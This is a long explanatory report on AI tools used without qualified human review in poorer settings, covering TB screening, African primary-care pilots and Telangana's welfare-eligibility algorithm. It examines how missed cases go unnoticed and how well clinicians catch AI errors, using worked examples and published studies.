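# AI without human review in low-resource settings: what goes unnoticed, and what lighter oversight could catch

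## What is a human backstop, and why do poor settings go without one?

A human backstop is a qualified person who can notice and correct an artificial intelligence (AI) system's error before it does harm. In many poorer countries, AI systems now advise health workers, answer patients' questions, score X-rays and remove social media posts, often with little or no review by such a person.

In a well-staffed hospital, computer-aided detection (CAD) software may score a chest X-ray for signs of tuberculosis (TB), and a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, then looks at the same image and can overrule the score. In Chad, mobile clinics X-ray Sudanese refugees in camps that have no radiologists. *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, told the World Economic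 Forum in January 2026 that AI was the only way to get those images interpreted. The camps are part of a wider effort in AI-based TB screening, into which the Global Fund has put US$170 million over four years.

The radiologist in the hospital does three jobs. She corrects single errors, such as when the software scores an old scar as active disease. She also notices patterns. After a few weeks of images from one ageing X-ray machine, she may realise that the software flags nearly all of them, and tell someone. Finally, she signs the report, which gives the patient, the hospital and, if necessary, a court a named person who answers for it. A cheaper arrangement may do one of these jobs tolerably and the others hardly at all. For example, a manager who looks at monthly totals could spot the faulty machine but would do nothing for the patient with the scar.

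The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI distinguish three arrangements for human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in each decision the system makes. With a human on the loop, people help design the system and monitor it as it runs, but don't approve each decision. With a human in command, someone controls the overall use of the system, including whether and when to use it. Legal and technical writers add a fourth arrangement, the human out of the loop, where nobody can intervene because nobody has the skill or the decisions come too fast.

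In TB screening, a radiologist who reads every image before the patient hears a result is in the loop. A programme manager who checks each week what share of images the software flagged at each site is on the loop. A health ministry official who can suspend the software is in command. If the clinic acts on the software's result with no human review, everyone is out of the loop.

A person can be "in the loop" without being able to do anything useful there. For example, a nurse who has never learned to read X-rays is in the loop if she must click "approve" on each X-ray result, but she can't act as a backstop. The European Union's AI Act tries to address this by requiring that the people who oversee high-risk systems, including medical ones, have the necessary competence and training. That rule is hard to follow where no such person exists.

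### How a backstop comes to be missing

The camps in Chad never had a radiologist, so without the software nobody would have read the X-rays. A service that lets qualified reviewers go to save money, as social media companies did when they cut moderation staff, is in a different position, even though software may decide alone in both cases. It is fair to compare the camps' software with leaving X-rays unread, but a service that cut its reviewers should be compared with what it provided the year before. Arguments about unsupervised AI often go wrong by using the comparison from one case for the other.

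A reviewer who exists in name only is harder to notice than a missing one. Much primary care in Kenya falls to clinical officers, mid-level practitioners with a three-year diploma. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues note in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) that such practitioners often face complex decisions without access to a senior colleague. In the Kenyan clinics where they ran their trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes. Suppose a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can answer questions and write, offers a diagnosis during such a visit. The clinical officer is formally the reviewer, but she may not have the time to doubt a fluent answer or the experience to know that it is wrong.

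The same question applies to health workers with less training. Rwanda has more than 60,000 community health workers, who have short training and serve a village or neighbourhood. Its technology minister told the Davos meeting that the government wants AI decision-support tools for them. Cullinan reported that about 70% of the cases they handle are malaria. A worker who sees malaria every day might well catch bad advice about it. She would most need the tool's help with the rare case that only looks like malaria, but that is also when she is least able to check its advice.

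Finally, people can discover some errors only after the decision. A person whom the TB software wrongly flags gives a sputum sample, and the laboratory clears him. Someone whose post disappears can appeal. A patient who gets bad advice from a chatbot can complain if she finds out that the advice was bad. All of these routes depend on something later contradicting the software, which does not happen with every error.

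### Two ways of being wrong

Whether an error comes to light depends on whether it is a missed case or a false alarm. A missed case, or false negative, is a person with the condition whom a test or system clears. A false alarm, or false positive, is a person without the condition whom it flags. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who are flagged, and specificity is the share of people without it who are cleared.

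Most screening software gives a score rather than a yes or no, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a person is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also flags more healthy people. The table shows this with invented numbers for 1,000 people, 20 of whom have TB.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | TB cases flagged | TB cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
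| Higher | 80% | 90% | 16 | 4 | 98 |
| Lower | 95% | 70% | 19 | 1 | 294 |

The lower threshold finds three more people with TB but requires 199 more laboratory tests. A programme short of tests has a reason to choose the higher threshold, so the choice is partly a decision about money, though it can look like a technical setting. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because software that cleared all 1,000 people would be right 98% of the time and miss everyone with TB.

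Under either threshold, the laboratory test identifies the false alarms but not the missed cases, because people with a clear result go home without giving a sample. A radiologist could still find those cases by reading every image. If a clinic had its scarce specialist read only the flagged images, it would have a backstop for false alarms but none for missed disease.

### Too few people, and too little money to hire them

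Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu and colleagues, whose data run to 2019. The OECD reports an average of 3.9 per 1,000 across its mostly rich member countries in 2023, up from 3.3 in 2013. That is roughly one doctor for every 3,300 people in sub-Saharan Africa and one for every 260 in the OECD. Doctors in OECD countries are concentrated in cities, and if the same is true in sub-Saharan Africa, rural areas there have even fewer doctors per person than the average suggests.

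The African region is also short of health workers when every kind is counted. In *Africa's health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify*, the World Health Organization (WHO) reports that the region had 5.72 million health workers in 2024, up from 4.3 million in 2018 but only 46% of what it needs. WHO projects a shortage of 5.85 million by 2030. Yet an estimated 943,000 trained health workers were unemployed in 2024. WHO adds that in several countries, more than half of newly qualified nurses, doctors and midwives cannot find a job soon after graduating.

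Sometimes nobody checks an AI's output because there is no money to pay someone who could. Much checking doesn't require a specialist. An out-of-work midwife, for example, could probably review a chatbot's answers about pregnancy rather well if there were money for her salary. But hiring unemployed health workers wouldn't fill every gap, since a new graduate can't do a radiologist's job and an unemployed nurse in the capital doesn't help a camp near the Sudanese border.

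That wage bill has become harder to pay. The United States shut down USAID, its foreign aid agency, and other Western governments also cut their aid budgets, by billions of dollars in all, according to Adegoke (2026) in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*. SQ Magazine, a technology site, puts the fall in global health aid at 27%, which should be treated as only a rough indication. Donors have turned to AI partly in response. Even Mark Suzman, chief executive of the Gates Foundation, said that AI efficiencies cannot make up for what governments have cut, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*.

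In the Kenyan trial, the language model cost about US$0.04 per patient. One minute of a reviewer's time costs more than that if she earns over US$2.40 an hour. That is little time to check a consultation, and if a proper check takes five minutes, it costs more than the model at any wage above US$0.48 an hour.

The totals look more manageable than the ratio. At US$0.04 per patient, the model cost a little under US$190 for the 4,693 patients in the AI arm of the trial's main analysis. Reviewing each of their visits for one minute would take 78 hours, about two working weeks for one person, spread over the trial's twelve weeks of enrolment. Many clinic chains could pay for that if they thought the checking was worth it. Patients in the AI arm also spent about US$0.15 less on antibiotics. After the model's cost is subtracted, the remaining US$0.11 would pay for a minute of review at up to US$6.60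 an hour.

These figures call for some caution. The antibiotic saving comes from an analysis the researchers added after the trial, and they say the comparison may be more complicated once the full cost of owning such a system is counted. The clinics belonged to a private urban network that already kept its records online. Sands pointed out at Davos that many African primary care facilities have no internet connection and some have no power. Someone would have to pay for those before the four cents could buy anything there.

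### Who saves and who pays

A clinic, ministry, donor or technology company that does without a reviewer saves her wage, and the saving appears in its budget immediately. A missed case of TB means months of illness and lost work for the patient, and perhaps for relatives he infects, but this harm appears in no budget, and the clinic that sent him home may never hear of it. An organisation can therefore cut its reviewers, see costs fall and complaints stay flat, and honestly conclude that nothing went wrong.

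Patients who had no reviewer to lose, such as people in the Chadian camps, may well be better off with the software, because they gain a reading even though they also bear its errors. But the person who decides where to economize is rarely the one who would be harmed by a mistake.

When technology is donated, the donor also pays part of the cost, at least at first. George (2026), in *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid*, argues that free services can leave behind data systems, work habits and running costs that make it steadily harder to change supplier. One of her examples is the three-year agreement between Rwanda and the AI company Anthropic, signed in February 2026, which includes training and free usage credits. The public announcement did not say what the government would pay once the credits ran out. A ministry that has to find that money later may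 well take it from the health budget that could have paid for people to check the system.

### Horizon1000 and the scale of what is coming

The best-known of these programmes is Horizon1000. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced it in January 2026, committing US$50 million in funding, technology and technical support. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) sets the goal of reaching 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. Bill Gates named Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries. Spread evenly, the commitment comes to US$50,000 per clinic, including technology and technical support.

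Rwanda planned to start the programme in more than 50 clinics, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The country has about one health worker per 1,000 people, while the global recommendation is four. A health ministry official told the agency that the tools should strengthen clinical judgement and not replace it. That makes clinicians the backstop, but they are already hurried, and the programme exists because there are too few of them. OpenAI's announcement does not describe any other way of checking the tools' output.

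Public accounts of the programme have so far repeated its targets. When Gates visited Rwanda in July 2026, allAfrica's *Bill Gates in Rwanda to Explore Health, AI Progress* (2026) still described the programme as aiming to reach 1,000 clinics, and so did George in late October. Neither said how many clinics it had reached.

The money behind such projects has grown much faster than the public evidence on them. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation said it would spend at least US$1 billion on AI over two years, with roughly 40% for health care, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). The health share is about eight times the size of Horizon1000, though it also covers work outside clinics, such as drug discovery. At Davos, Bill Gates said that people in Africa should have a free AI "health advisor" as a basic capability.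 Patients could consult one at home with no clinician present.

Rwanda also shows why "low-resource" needs careful use, since it has two meanings. A low-resource setting is a place or service short of the trained people, money or equipment that a task normally needs. A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data for building AI systems, though it may have tens of millions of speakers. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A clinic can be very short of doctors yet keep all its notes in English, which supplied more than 90% of the training data for early large language models, according to the Gates Foundation. A rich social media company can use software to process a language that none of its staff can read and for which it has hardly any data.

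Many Rwandan clinics face both problems. About three quarters of the population speak Kinyarwanda, the Associated Press reported, and Audace Niyonkuru, who runs the Rwandan AI and data company Digital Umuganda, warned that tools that don't work in it would be "a serious barrier to effective care". A tool that works in Kinyarwanda removes that barrier but is harder to check, because the reviewer must both know medicine and read Kinyarwanda. The developer therefore cannot simply hand the job to doctors in another country, even if it can afford to pay them.

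## What happens to mistakes that nobody checks?

When no qualified person reviews an AI system's decisions, the harm depends on how many true cases the system misses and how many of those a reviewer would have caught. A simple formula combines the two:

*Missed cases left over = cases × (1 − sensitivity) × (1 − share reviewed × share of misses the reviewer catches)*

"Share reviewed" here means the share of missed cases that the reviewer sees. If she reads half of the cleared cases, picked at random, and catches 60% of the misses among them, she removes 30% of all misses, leaving 70%. If she reads only the cases the system flagged, the share reviewed is zero.

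Suppose a group of clinics uses software for triage, or sorting people by how urgently they need care. In this invented example, the clinics see 100,000 people in a year, 2,000 of whom need urgent care, and the software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It flags 1,800 of the urgent cases and misses 200. It also flags 9,800 non-urgent cases and clears the other 88,200. So 200 of the 88,400 people it clears need urgent care.

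If an AI wrongly clears 200 people who need care, a reviewer who reads every cleared case and catches 60% of the misses still leaves 80 people without that care. A tired reviewer who catches 20% leaves 160. With no reviewer, all 200 go without care, and nobody knows how many people were missed.

Reviewing all those cases is dull work. Only one cleared person in 442 is a miss, so even the better reviewer reads about 740 cases for each one she finds. At a minute per case, reviewing them all takes 1,473 hours, or about 37 forty-hour weeks. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. If she wrongly recalls 1% of the people the software correctly cleared, she sends 882 more people for examinations they don't need. A manager could reasonably question whether this is the best use of a nurse's time, but would need to know how many misses there are to decide.

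### Why the records look too good

The clinics in the example examine everyone the software flags, confirming 1,800 urgent cases and clearing 9,800 false alarms. Nobody examines the 88,400 people with a clear result. A manager who calculates sensitivity from these records divides the urgent cases the software flagged by all the urgent cases on file. Both numbers are 1,800, so he gets 100%, when the true figure is 90%.

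Verification bias arises when people with a positive result are more likely than others to get the examination that shows whether the result was correct. A reviewer reduces this bias because the missed cases she finds enter the records.

| Reviewer of the cleared cases | Misses found | Misses left | Sensitivity calculated from the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60% | 120 | 80 | 93.8% |
| Catches 20% | 40 | 160 | 97.8% |
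| None | 0 | 200 | 100% |

The software appears better when a reviewer catches fewer of its misses. A manager who compared these three arrangements using only the clinics' own records would conclude that the software worked best when nobody checked it.

He could use the developer's figure instead. If the developer measured a sensitivity of 90% elsewhere, 1,800 confirmed cases imply 2,000 urgent cases and 200 misses. But if the software catches only 75% of urgent cases among these patients, the same 1,800 imply 2,400 urgent cases and 600 misses. The clinics' records are equally consistent with both. Examining a random sample of the people with a clear result would help distinguish between them, but the sample would have to be large because misses are so rare.

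This loss of information adds to the harm done to the 200 patients. The manager can't tell whether a reviewer would be worth the wages, or whether a rival product would do better. The developer can't see which patients the software gets wrong. If the developer trains the next version on the clinics' records, it will treat the 200 missed patients as correctly cleared, and the new version may learn to clear similar patients.

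### Repeated faults, drift and untraced harm

Fifty clinicians in fifty clinics make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of urgent cases independently of the others, any two of them will both miss only 1%. In the example, a second clinician would miss about 20 of the 200 missed cases, while the same software, given the same information in a second clinic, would miss all 200 again. Real clinicians are not fully independent, since some cases are hard for everybody, but a second opinion from a colleague is still much more useful than one from the same program.

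A single correction to a shared fault can reach every clinic overnight, but only after someone finds the fault. Retraining fifty clinicians would take much longer.

Performance can also drift as patients or equipment change. Suppose the clinics buy cheaper blood pressure monitors that read slightly low, and the AI's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. It then misses 400 urgent cases instead of 200. Confirmed urgent cases fall from 1,800 to 1,600, and a manager might think patients were healthier that year. The total number of flagged patients falls from 11,600 to 11,400, a drop of less than 2%, which the manager would probably ignore.

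Suppose instead that specificity falls from 90% to 80%. False alarms double to 19,600, and the staff who have to examine these people complain within days. A programme without reviewers is therefore likely to correct a rise in false alarms, but a rise in missed cases could easily go uncorrected for years.

Finally, people may notice the harm without connecting it to the software. If 200 misses a year are spread over fifty clinics, each clinic has an average of four, among about 1,770 people the software cleared. One of the four may get worse and go to a hospital in another district, where a doctor records his illness without knowing that software cleared him three weeks earlier. Another may die at home. A clinic that can't follow up its patients won't learn of either case, which can make the software look safer.

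### The cancelled ration cards of Telangana

A court ordered officials in the Indian state of Telangana to recheck decisions that an algorithm had helped them make. The case is about food, not health care, but it provides some real numbers.

Poor families in Telangana hold ration cards that entitle them to subsidised food. Officials used to check eligibility by visiting homes and inspecting documents. In 2016 the state began using Samagra Vedika, a system that combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation published with Al Jazeera, describes how it works. A family can't have a card if it owns a car or a business, for example, or if a member has a regular job. When the system finds a disqualifying record that seems to match a family, it tags the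 family as ineligible.

Matching records is difficult because government offices spell and abbreviate the same name in many ways, so the software can't just look for identical entries. Amnesty International (2024) explains that such software compares pairs of records and scores how likely they are to describe the same person. In Telangana, it appears to use name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name. Pairs that score above a threshold count as a match. Amnesty argues that a state that has paid for such a system needs it to find fraud, and so has a reason to set the threshold low and accept more false matches. A false match can record a stranger's car as belonging to a family that has none.

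The harmful error here is the false alarm. A wrongly flagged family could lose its food, often without the further check that follows a flag in TB screening.

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, the state capital, peels garlic for a living. The state cancelled her family's card in 2016. Officials took four years to answer her renewal application, then rejected it because the system had mistaken her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, for a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. With help from a local charity, she traced the car's real owner. Officials accepted that the algorithm was wrong but then turned her down again, saying her income was too high. The investigation found that this was also untrue.

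Telangana's rules still required physical verification, and officials could overrule the system if they gave reasons and evidence. In practice, nobody visited Bee's home, and the investigation found that officials often sided with the algorithm even when a family had proof. Because officials had to explain themselves only when they overruled the system, busy officials had a strong incentive to accept its decisions.

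Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's information technology department, defended the system to the reporters. He said that in-person verification had been opaque and had led to corruption, and that departments had tested the system on samples and found "very high levels of accuracy". His point about corruption is a fair reminder that the old arrangement was not a perfect safeguard, since officials with the power to correct wrong decisions can also take bribes for favourable ones. His accuracy claim is hard to assess because the state published no data that would let anyone else confirm it.

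### What the recheck found

Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice, according to the Pulitzer Center. Some of those cancellations must have happened before the algorithm was introduced in 2016. The activist S Q Masood challenged the cancellations in court, and the state's High Court dismissed his petition in 2021.

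S Q Masood then appealed to the Supreme Court of India. In April 2022 the court ordered the state to carry out a field verification of all the cards it had cancelled under central government directives of 2016 (*S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana*, 2022). The order puts the number at 1.9 million, while Deccan Herald reported 2.1 million and said the state had used 17 criteria. The judges also demanded a sworn statement on what checks, if any, officials had made before cancelling. "It is not a luxury litigation," they told the state's lawyers (Chowdhury, 2022, *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification*).

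The order, which does not mention an algorithm, made people check the outcomes, whether the original mistake came from the matching software, an old database or a careless official.

By July 2022 Telangana had received 491,899 applications for verification and processed 205,734 of them. It approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. The state's cards cover about 3.2 people each, based on the state totals in The Siasat Daily's *Uttam reviews arrangements for smart ration card lunch on Aug 15* (2026), so those approvals would restore food to roughly 50,000 people.

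The investigation concludes that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards, but the figures don't support that. The court had ordered checks on all the cancelled cards, whereas the figures cover only people who applied, and fewer than half of them. That leaves out about 1.7 million of the 1.9 million cards.

The families who applied are not a random sample. They had to know that their card was gone, believe that they had a case and have the time to pursue it. A family that really did own a car had little reason to apply, which would make errors more common among the applicants' cards than among all cancelled cards, and 7.5% too high as an estimate for the whole group. But some of the people with the strongest claims could not apply. They may have moved away for work, been too ill to queue at an office, or died. Their absence would make the estimate too low. The published figures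 don't show which effect is larger.

Approval also doesn't always mean that the original decision was wrong. A family that sold its car in 2019 could get its card back even though the cancellation had been correct. Conversely, Bee's experience shows that officials can admit a false match and still refuse the card on other grounds.

If 7.5% of all 491,899 applicants had good claims, the state wrongly cut off about 37,000 families. If the same share held for all 1.9 million cards, the figure would be about 143,000. Both figures are guesses, but officials who rechecked claims did find more than 15,000 families who should have had cards. The state had previously described the people it removed as fraudulent claimants.

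The government had also said that the system assigned a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, and that it had corrected most of those errors. The investigation treats 7.5% as proof that the real rate was higher, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the government's counts false matches and the 7.5% counts successful applicants. Even an error rate of 5% across 1.86 million cancellations would mean 93,000 families.

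The quality of the rechecking is uncertain too. An official in Hyderabad told The Siasat Daily that her office was supposed to re-verify about 163,000 cards in 15 days, though rain might delay it. At almost 11,000 cards a day, officials probably could not have visited many homes, and a hurried check may well have repeated some of the original mistakes.

### Why the errors took so long to count

Masood told the newspaper that the algorithm would merge two people who had the same name and lived in the same area. A fault like that affects every neighbourhood where names repeat, but a local official who sees one odd case can't know there are thousands. According to Amnesty, Haryana, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka, and Jammu and Kashmir have also built similar systems.

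Haryana's family database recorded living pensioners as dead. The Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024) tells how Dhuli Chand, aged 102, staged a wedding procession to government offices in 2022 to show he was alive. Thousands of others then came forward, and the state set up camps to review complaints. In August 2023 its chief minister said the state had stopped the old-age pensions of 63,353 people because of the database, and officials had later found 44,050 of them (70%) eligible.

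Haryana's figure is more than nine times Telangana's 7.5%, but the two aren't directly comparable because Haryana's is a share of everyone whose pension the state had stopped on this basis, while Telangana's is a share of the applications it had processed. The reporters could not establish whether Haryana's errors came from bad data entry or from the algorithm. Corrections did not always reach every database. One couple got their status changed to "alive" in one database, but another database still listed them as dead.

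*How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) reports that officials in Haryana treated such errors as routine "administrative" issues rather than failures of the technology. Harm often goes untraced this way. A clerk who corrects one pensioner's record solves that person's problem, but unless someone adds up the corrections, nobody learns that the database has a fault.

Counting these mistakes from outside is slow. Shrivastava (2024) recounts in *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part I)* that he and his colleague Tapasya filed more than 50 public records requests over two years. They eventually pieced together the total number of errors from papers that governments had submitted to courts and a state assembly. Amnesty International spent a year trying to audit the Telangana system. The state had refused to release the code, saying it belonged to the supplier,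 and the researchers could not afford a similar product from the same company.

India's central government may not know how many ration cards have been cancelled because of electronic identity checks. Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* reports that states have deleted 24.9 million cards since 2020, for various reasons. Many states now require cardholders to confirm their identity electronically. When a member of parliament asked about cancellations resulting from this requirement, the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution replied that it had no data on them.

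All this happened even though the errors were unusually easy for the victims to detect. A family notices when its rice stops coming, and a pensioner who is told he is recorded as dead knows the record is wrong. A patient whom triage software wrongly clears usually gets no sign of the mistake.

### Telangana since the court order

The problem continued after the court's order. In November 2023 the High Court held that another woman, whom the system had also wrongly tagged as a car owner, was eligible for a card, but only when the state next issued new ones. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that when the state invited applications in January 2024, it used the same system to vet them.

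Officials later brought back some in-person checks. The Siasat Daily's *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* describes teams visiting applicants' homes. Hyderabad News Hunt's *76,842 ration cards to be cancelled after ground-level verification* reports that, in another exercise, the central government flagged people who had not collected food for six months, and the state made local inquiries before preparing to delete 76,842 names. This is closer to the order the judges wanted, in which a person checks cases flagged in the data before anyone loses food.

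The Siasat Daily reported that by August 2026 Telangana had 10.6 million ration cards covering 34.3 million people, up from about 9 million cards when the door-to-door checks began. Some of the new cards may have gone to families who had wrongly lost their old ones, but the totals don't show how many.

The state is also considering a plan that would again reduce human checking. South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026) reports that the chief minister has ordered a single welfare card for every resident and AI-based profiling meant to eliminate the "human interface" in welfare. In July 2026 the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, and the charity that had helped Bee asked him to drop the plan. They also asked the state to require human review before anyone loses a benefit, and to carry out the field verification the Supreme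 Court had ordered more than four years earlier.

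## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Campaigners want human review in Telangana. How much it would protect people depends on how often reviewers overrule the machine when it is wrong, and in experiments doctors and nurses often fail to do so.

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. In triage, reviewers may therefore not recheck a result that the system reports as clear.

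### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions presented as coming from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

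| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the cases right when the software's suggestion was wrong. These rates may not carry over to ordinary practice, since hopefully no hospital would use software that is wrong 30% of the time.

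A trial in Pakistan tested whether training doctors in AI protects them from its errors. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025 they diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

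*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The difference after statistical adjustment was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

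The average fall probably understates how much a wrong recommendation misled the people who read it. Half of the cases had no planted error, so if the whole fall came from the other half, it was about 28 points in those cases. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician.

Many poor clinics rely on nurses, and a small experiment suggests nurses have similar trouble catching AI errors. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 clinicians, 59 of them registered nurses, 21 short cases each. Eleven of the 21 AI recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748), even though they learned after every case whether the AI had been right. They also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations,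 so they seem to have had doubts they didn't act on. This was a pilot with a paid online panel, and the researchers did not verify anyone's credentials.

The mammogram and Pakistani studies compared wrong advice with right advice. Some of the gap therefore comes from the help that right advice gave, and neither study shows how the doctors would have done alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) made a better comparison. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients who had hard-to-diagnose conditions. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some.

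When the assistant was wrong, physicians gave a matching wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations if they could see its suggestions and in 38.8% if they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and the authors' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant. Physicians in the second group made the same mistakes as the assistant without seeing its suggestions, so warning reviewers about automation bias would not prevent errors of that kind.

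### What a reviewer needs

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that lists four conditions for effective review. The reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. She also needs medical competence, some information that doesn't come from the machine, and confidence that nobody will punish her for overruling it.

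Reviewers competent to catch AI errors are hardest to find where AI is most useful. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* reports a trial with 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands. Access to GPT-4o improved their performance on standard written cases by 18% in Kenya, 10.7% in Indonesia and 7.2% in the Netherlands. The trial included no planted errors, so it mainly shows the value of advice that is usually good. But a doctor who gains a lot from the model's knowledge probably lacks some of the knowledge needed to contradict it, and a clinical officer is likely to be in that position more often.

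Independent information matters because a machine's mistakes can look well supported. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant that cites medical sources for its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered questions alone, then saw the assistant's answers and sources and could revise their own answers. In the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 (64.6%).

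A physician held firm against the assistant's wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when she judged that none of the sources supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when she thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and a physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. Still, the assistant had picked the sources as well as the answer, so reading them was a poor substitute for an independent check.

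A clinician can get independent information by examining the patient, ordering a laboratory test or asking a colleague. A clinician working alone in a clinic with no laboratory can only examine the patient. A reviewer in a distant office who reads a chatbot's summary of a conversation may have no independent information. If the summary leaves out the patient's chest pain, she can't know that he mentioned it.

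Clinicians also have little time to review recommendations. The Pakistani physicians had 12.5 minutes per written case, with no patient in the room, while the median visit in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes. The Spanish assistant lengthened consultations by 10.7%. For a clinical officer who sees 40 patients a day for 11 minutes each, that would add 47 minutes to a day already over seven hours long. Researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) suggests the answer may depend on the task. But a reviewer who doubts a recommendation still needs time to look into it.

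The authority to overrule an AI tool is worth little if using it brings too much extra work or risk. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) describes a specialist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, while an AI tool flags the cyst as probable cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document and justify her decision and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool was right. Telangana's officials had a similar incentive to agree with the algorithm. A junior health worker whose supervisor or donor is keen on the tool may find it even harder to disagree.

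### Who gets the blame

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this "clinician in the loop" approach shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and that patients can't rely on it as a failsafe. They say it assumes that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can also reliably detect the errors of complex systems they can't see inside.

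In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), Price, a legal scholar at the University of Michigan, observes that regulators can handle some governance of medical AI centrally and hospitals can handle some locally, but that much of it falls to the individual clinician. He wants policymakers to rely less on clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

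A more sweeping critique, *Who's really in the loop* (Abulibdeh et al., The Lancet, June 2026), argues that human review of medical AI offers more symbolic reassurance than real protection, for three reasons. AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale. A lone reviewer, whom the rules treat as neutral, can miss harms to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. And clinicians work under constraints that keep them from properly questioning the AI's output.

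They apply the last point to low- and middle-income countries, where clinicians often have very large patient loads. They call oversight that assumes a person is always available "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing" in such places. It could increase risk if, for example, a ministry accepts a poorly tested tool because it believes clinicians will catch the mistakes. The authors would give communities the power to suspend harmful systems and make the organisations that design and deploy them liable.

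Both articles present arguments rather than new measurements of how often reviewers fail. Their case about blame is stronger than their case about safety because it doesn't depend on the failure rate. A clinical officer who catches half of a system's errors has done something useful, but she could still be held responsible for the other half. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, sensibly recommends that regulators consider whether the person who signed off on an algorithm's work had the competence and conditions to check it, and not assign responsibility based on the signature alone.

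### Reviewers do catch some errors

The best evidence in favor of human reviewers comes from *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had an AI system that recommended treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system did well on average but worse with complicated patients. They gave its advice to 228 US critical care physicians for a handful of complicated written cases, and a panel of five experts rated the possible treatments.

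If the physicians had always followed the system's single recommendation, 31.8% of their choices would have been optimal. Instead, 56.3% were. When the recommendation was poor, they often picked a similar but better treatment. Physicians without AI advice chose optimally 47.1% of the time, and the difference from 56.3% could be due to chance. The median decision took 106 seconds, so a specialist may not need long to improve on bad advice. A generalist would probably find this harder.

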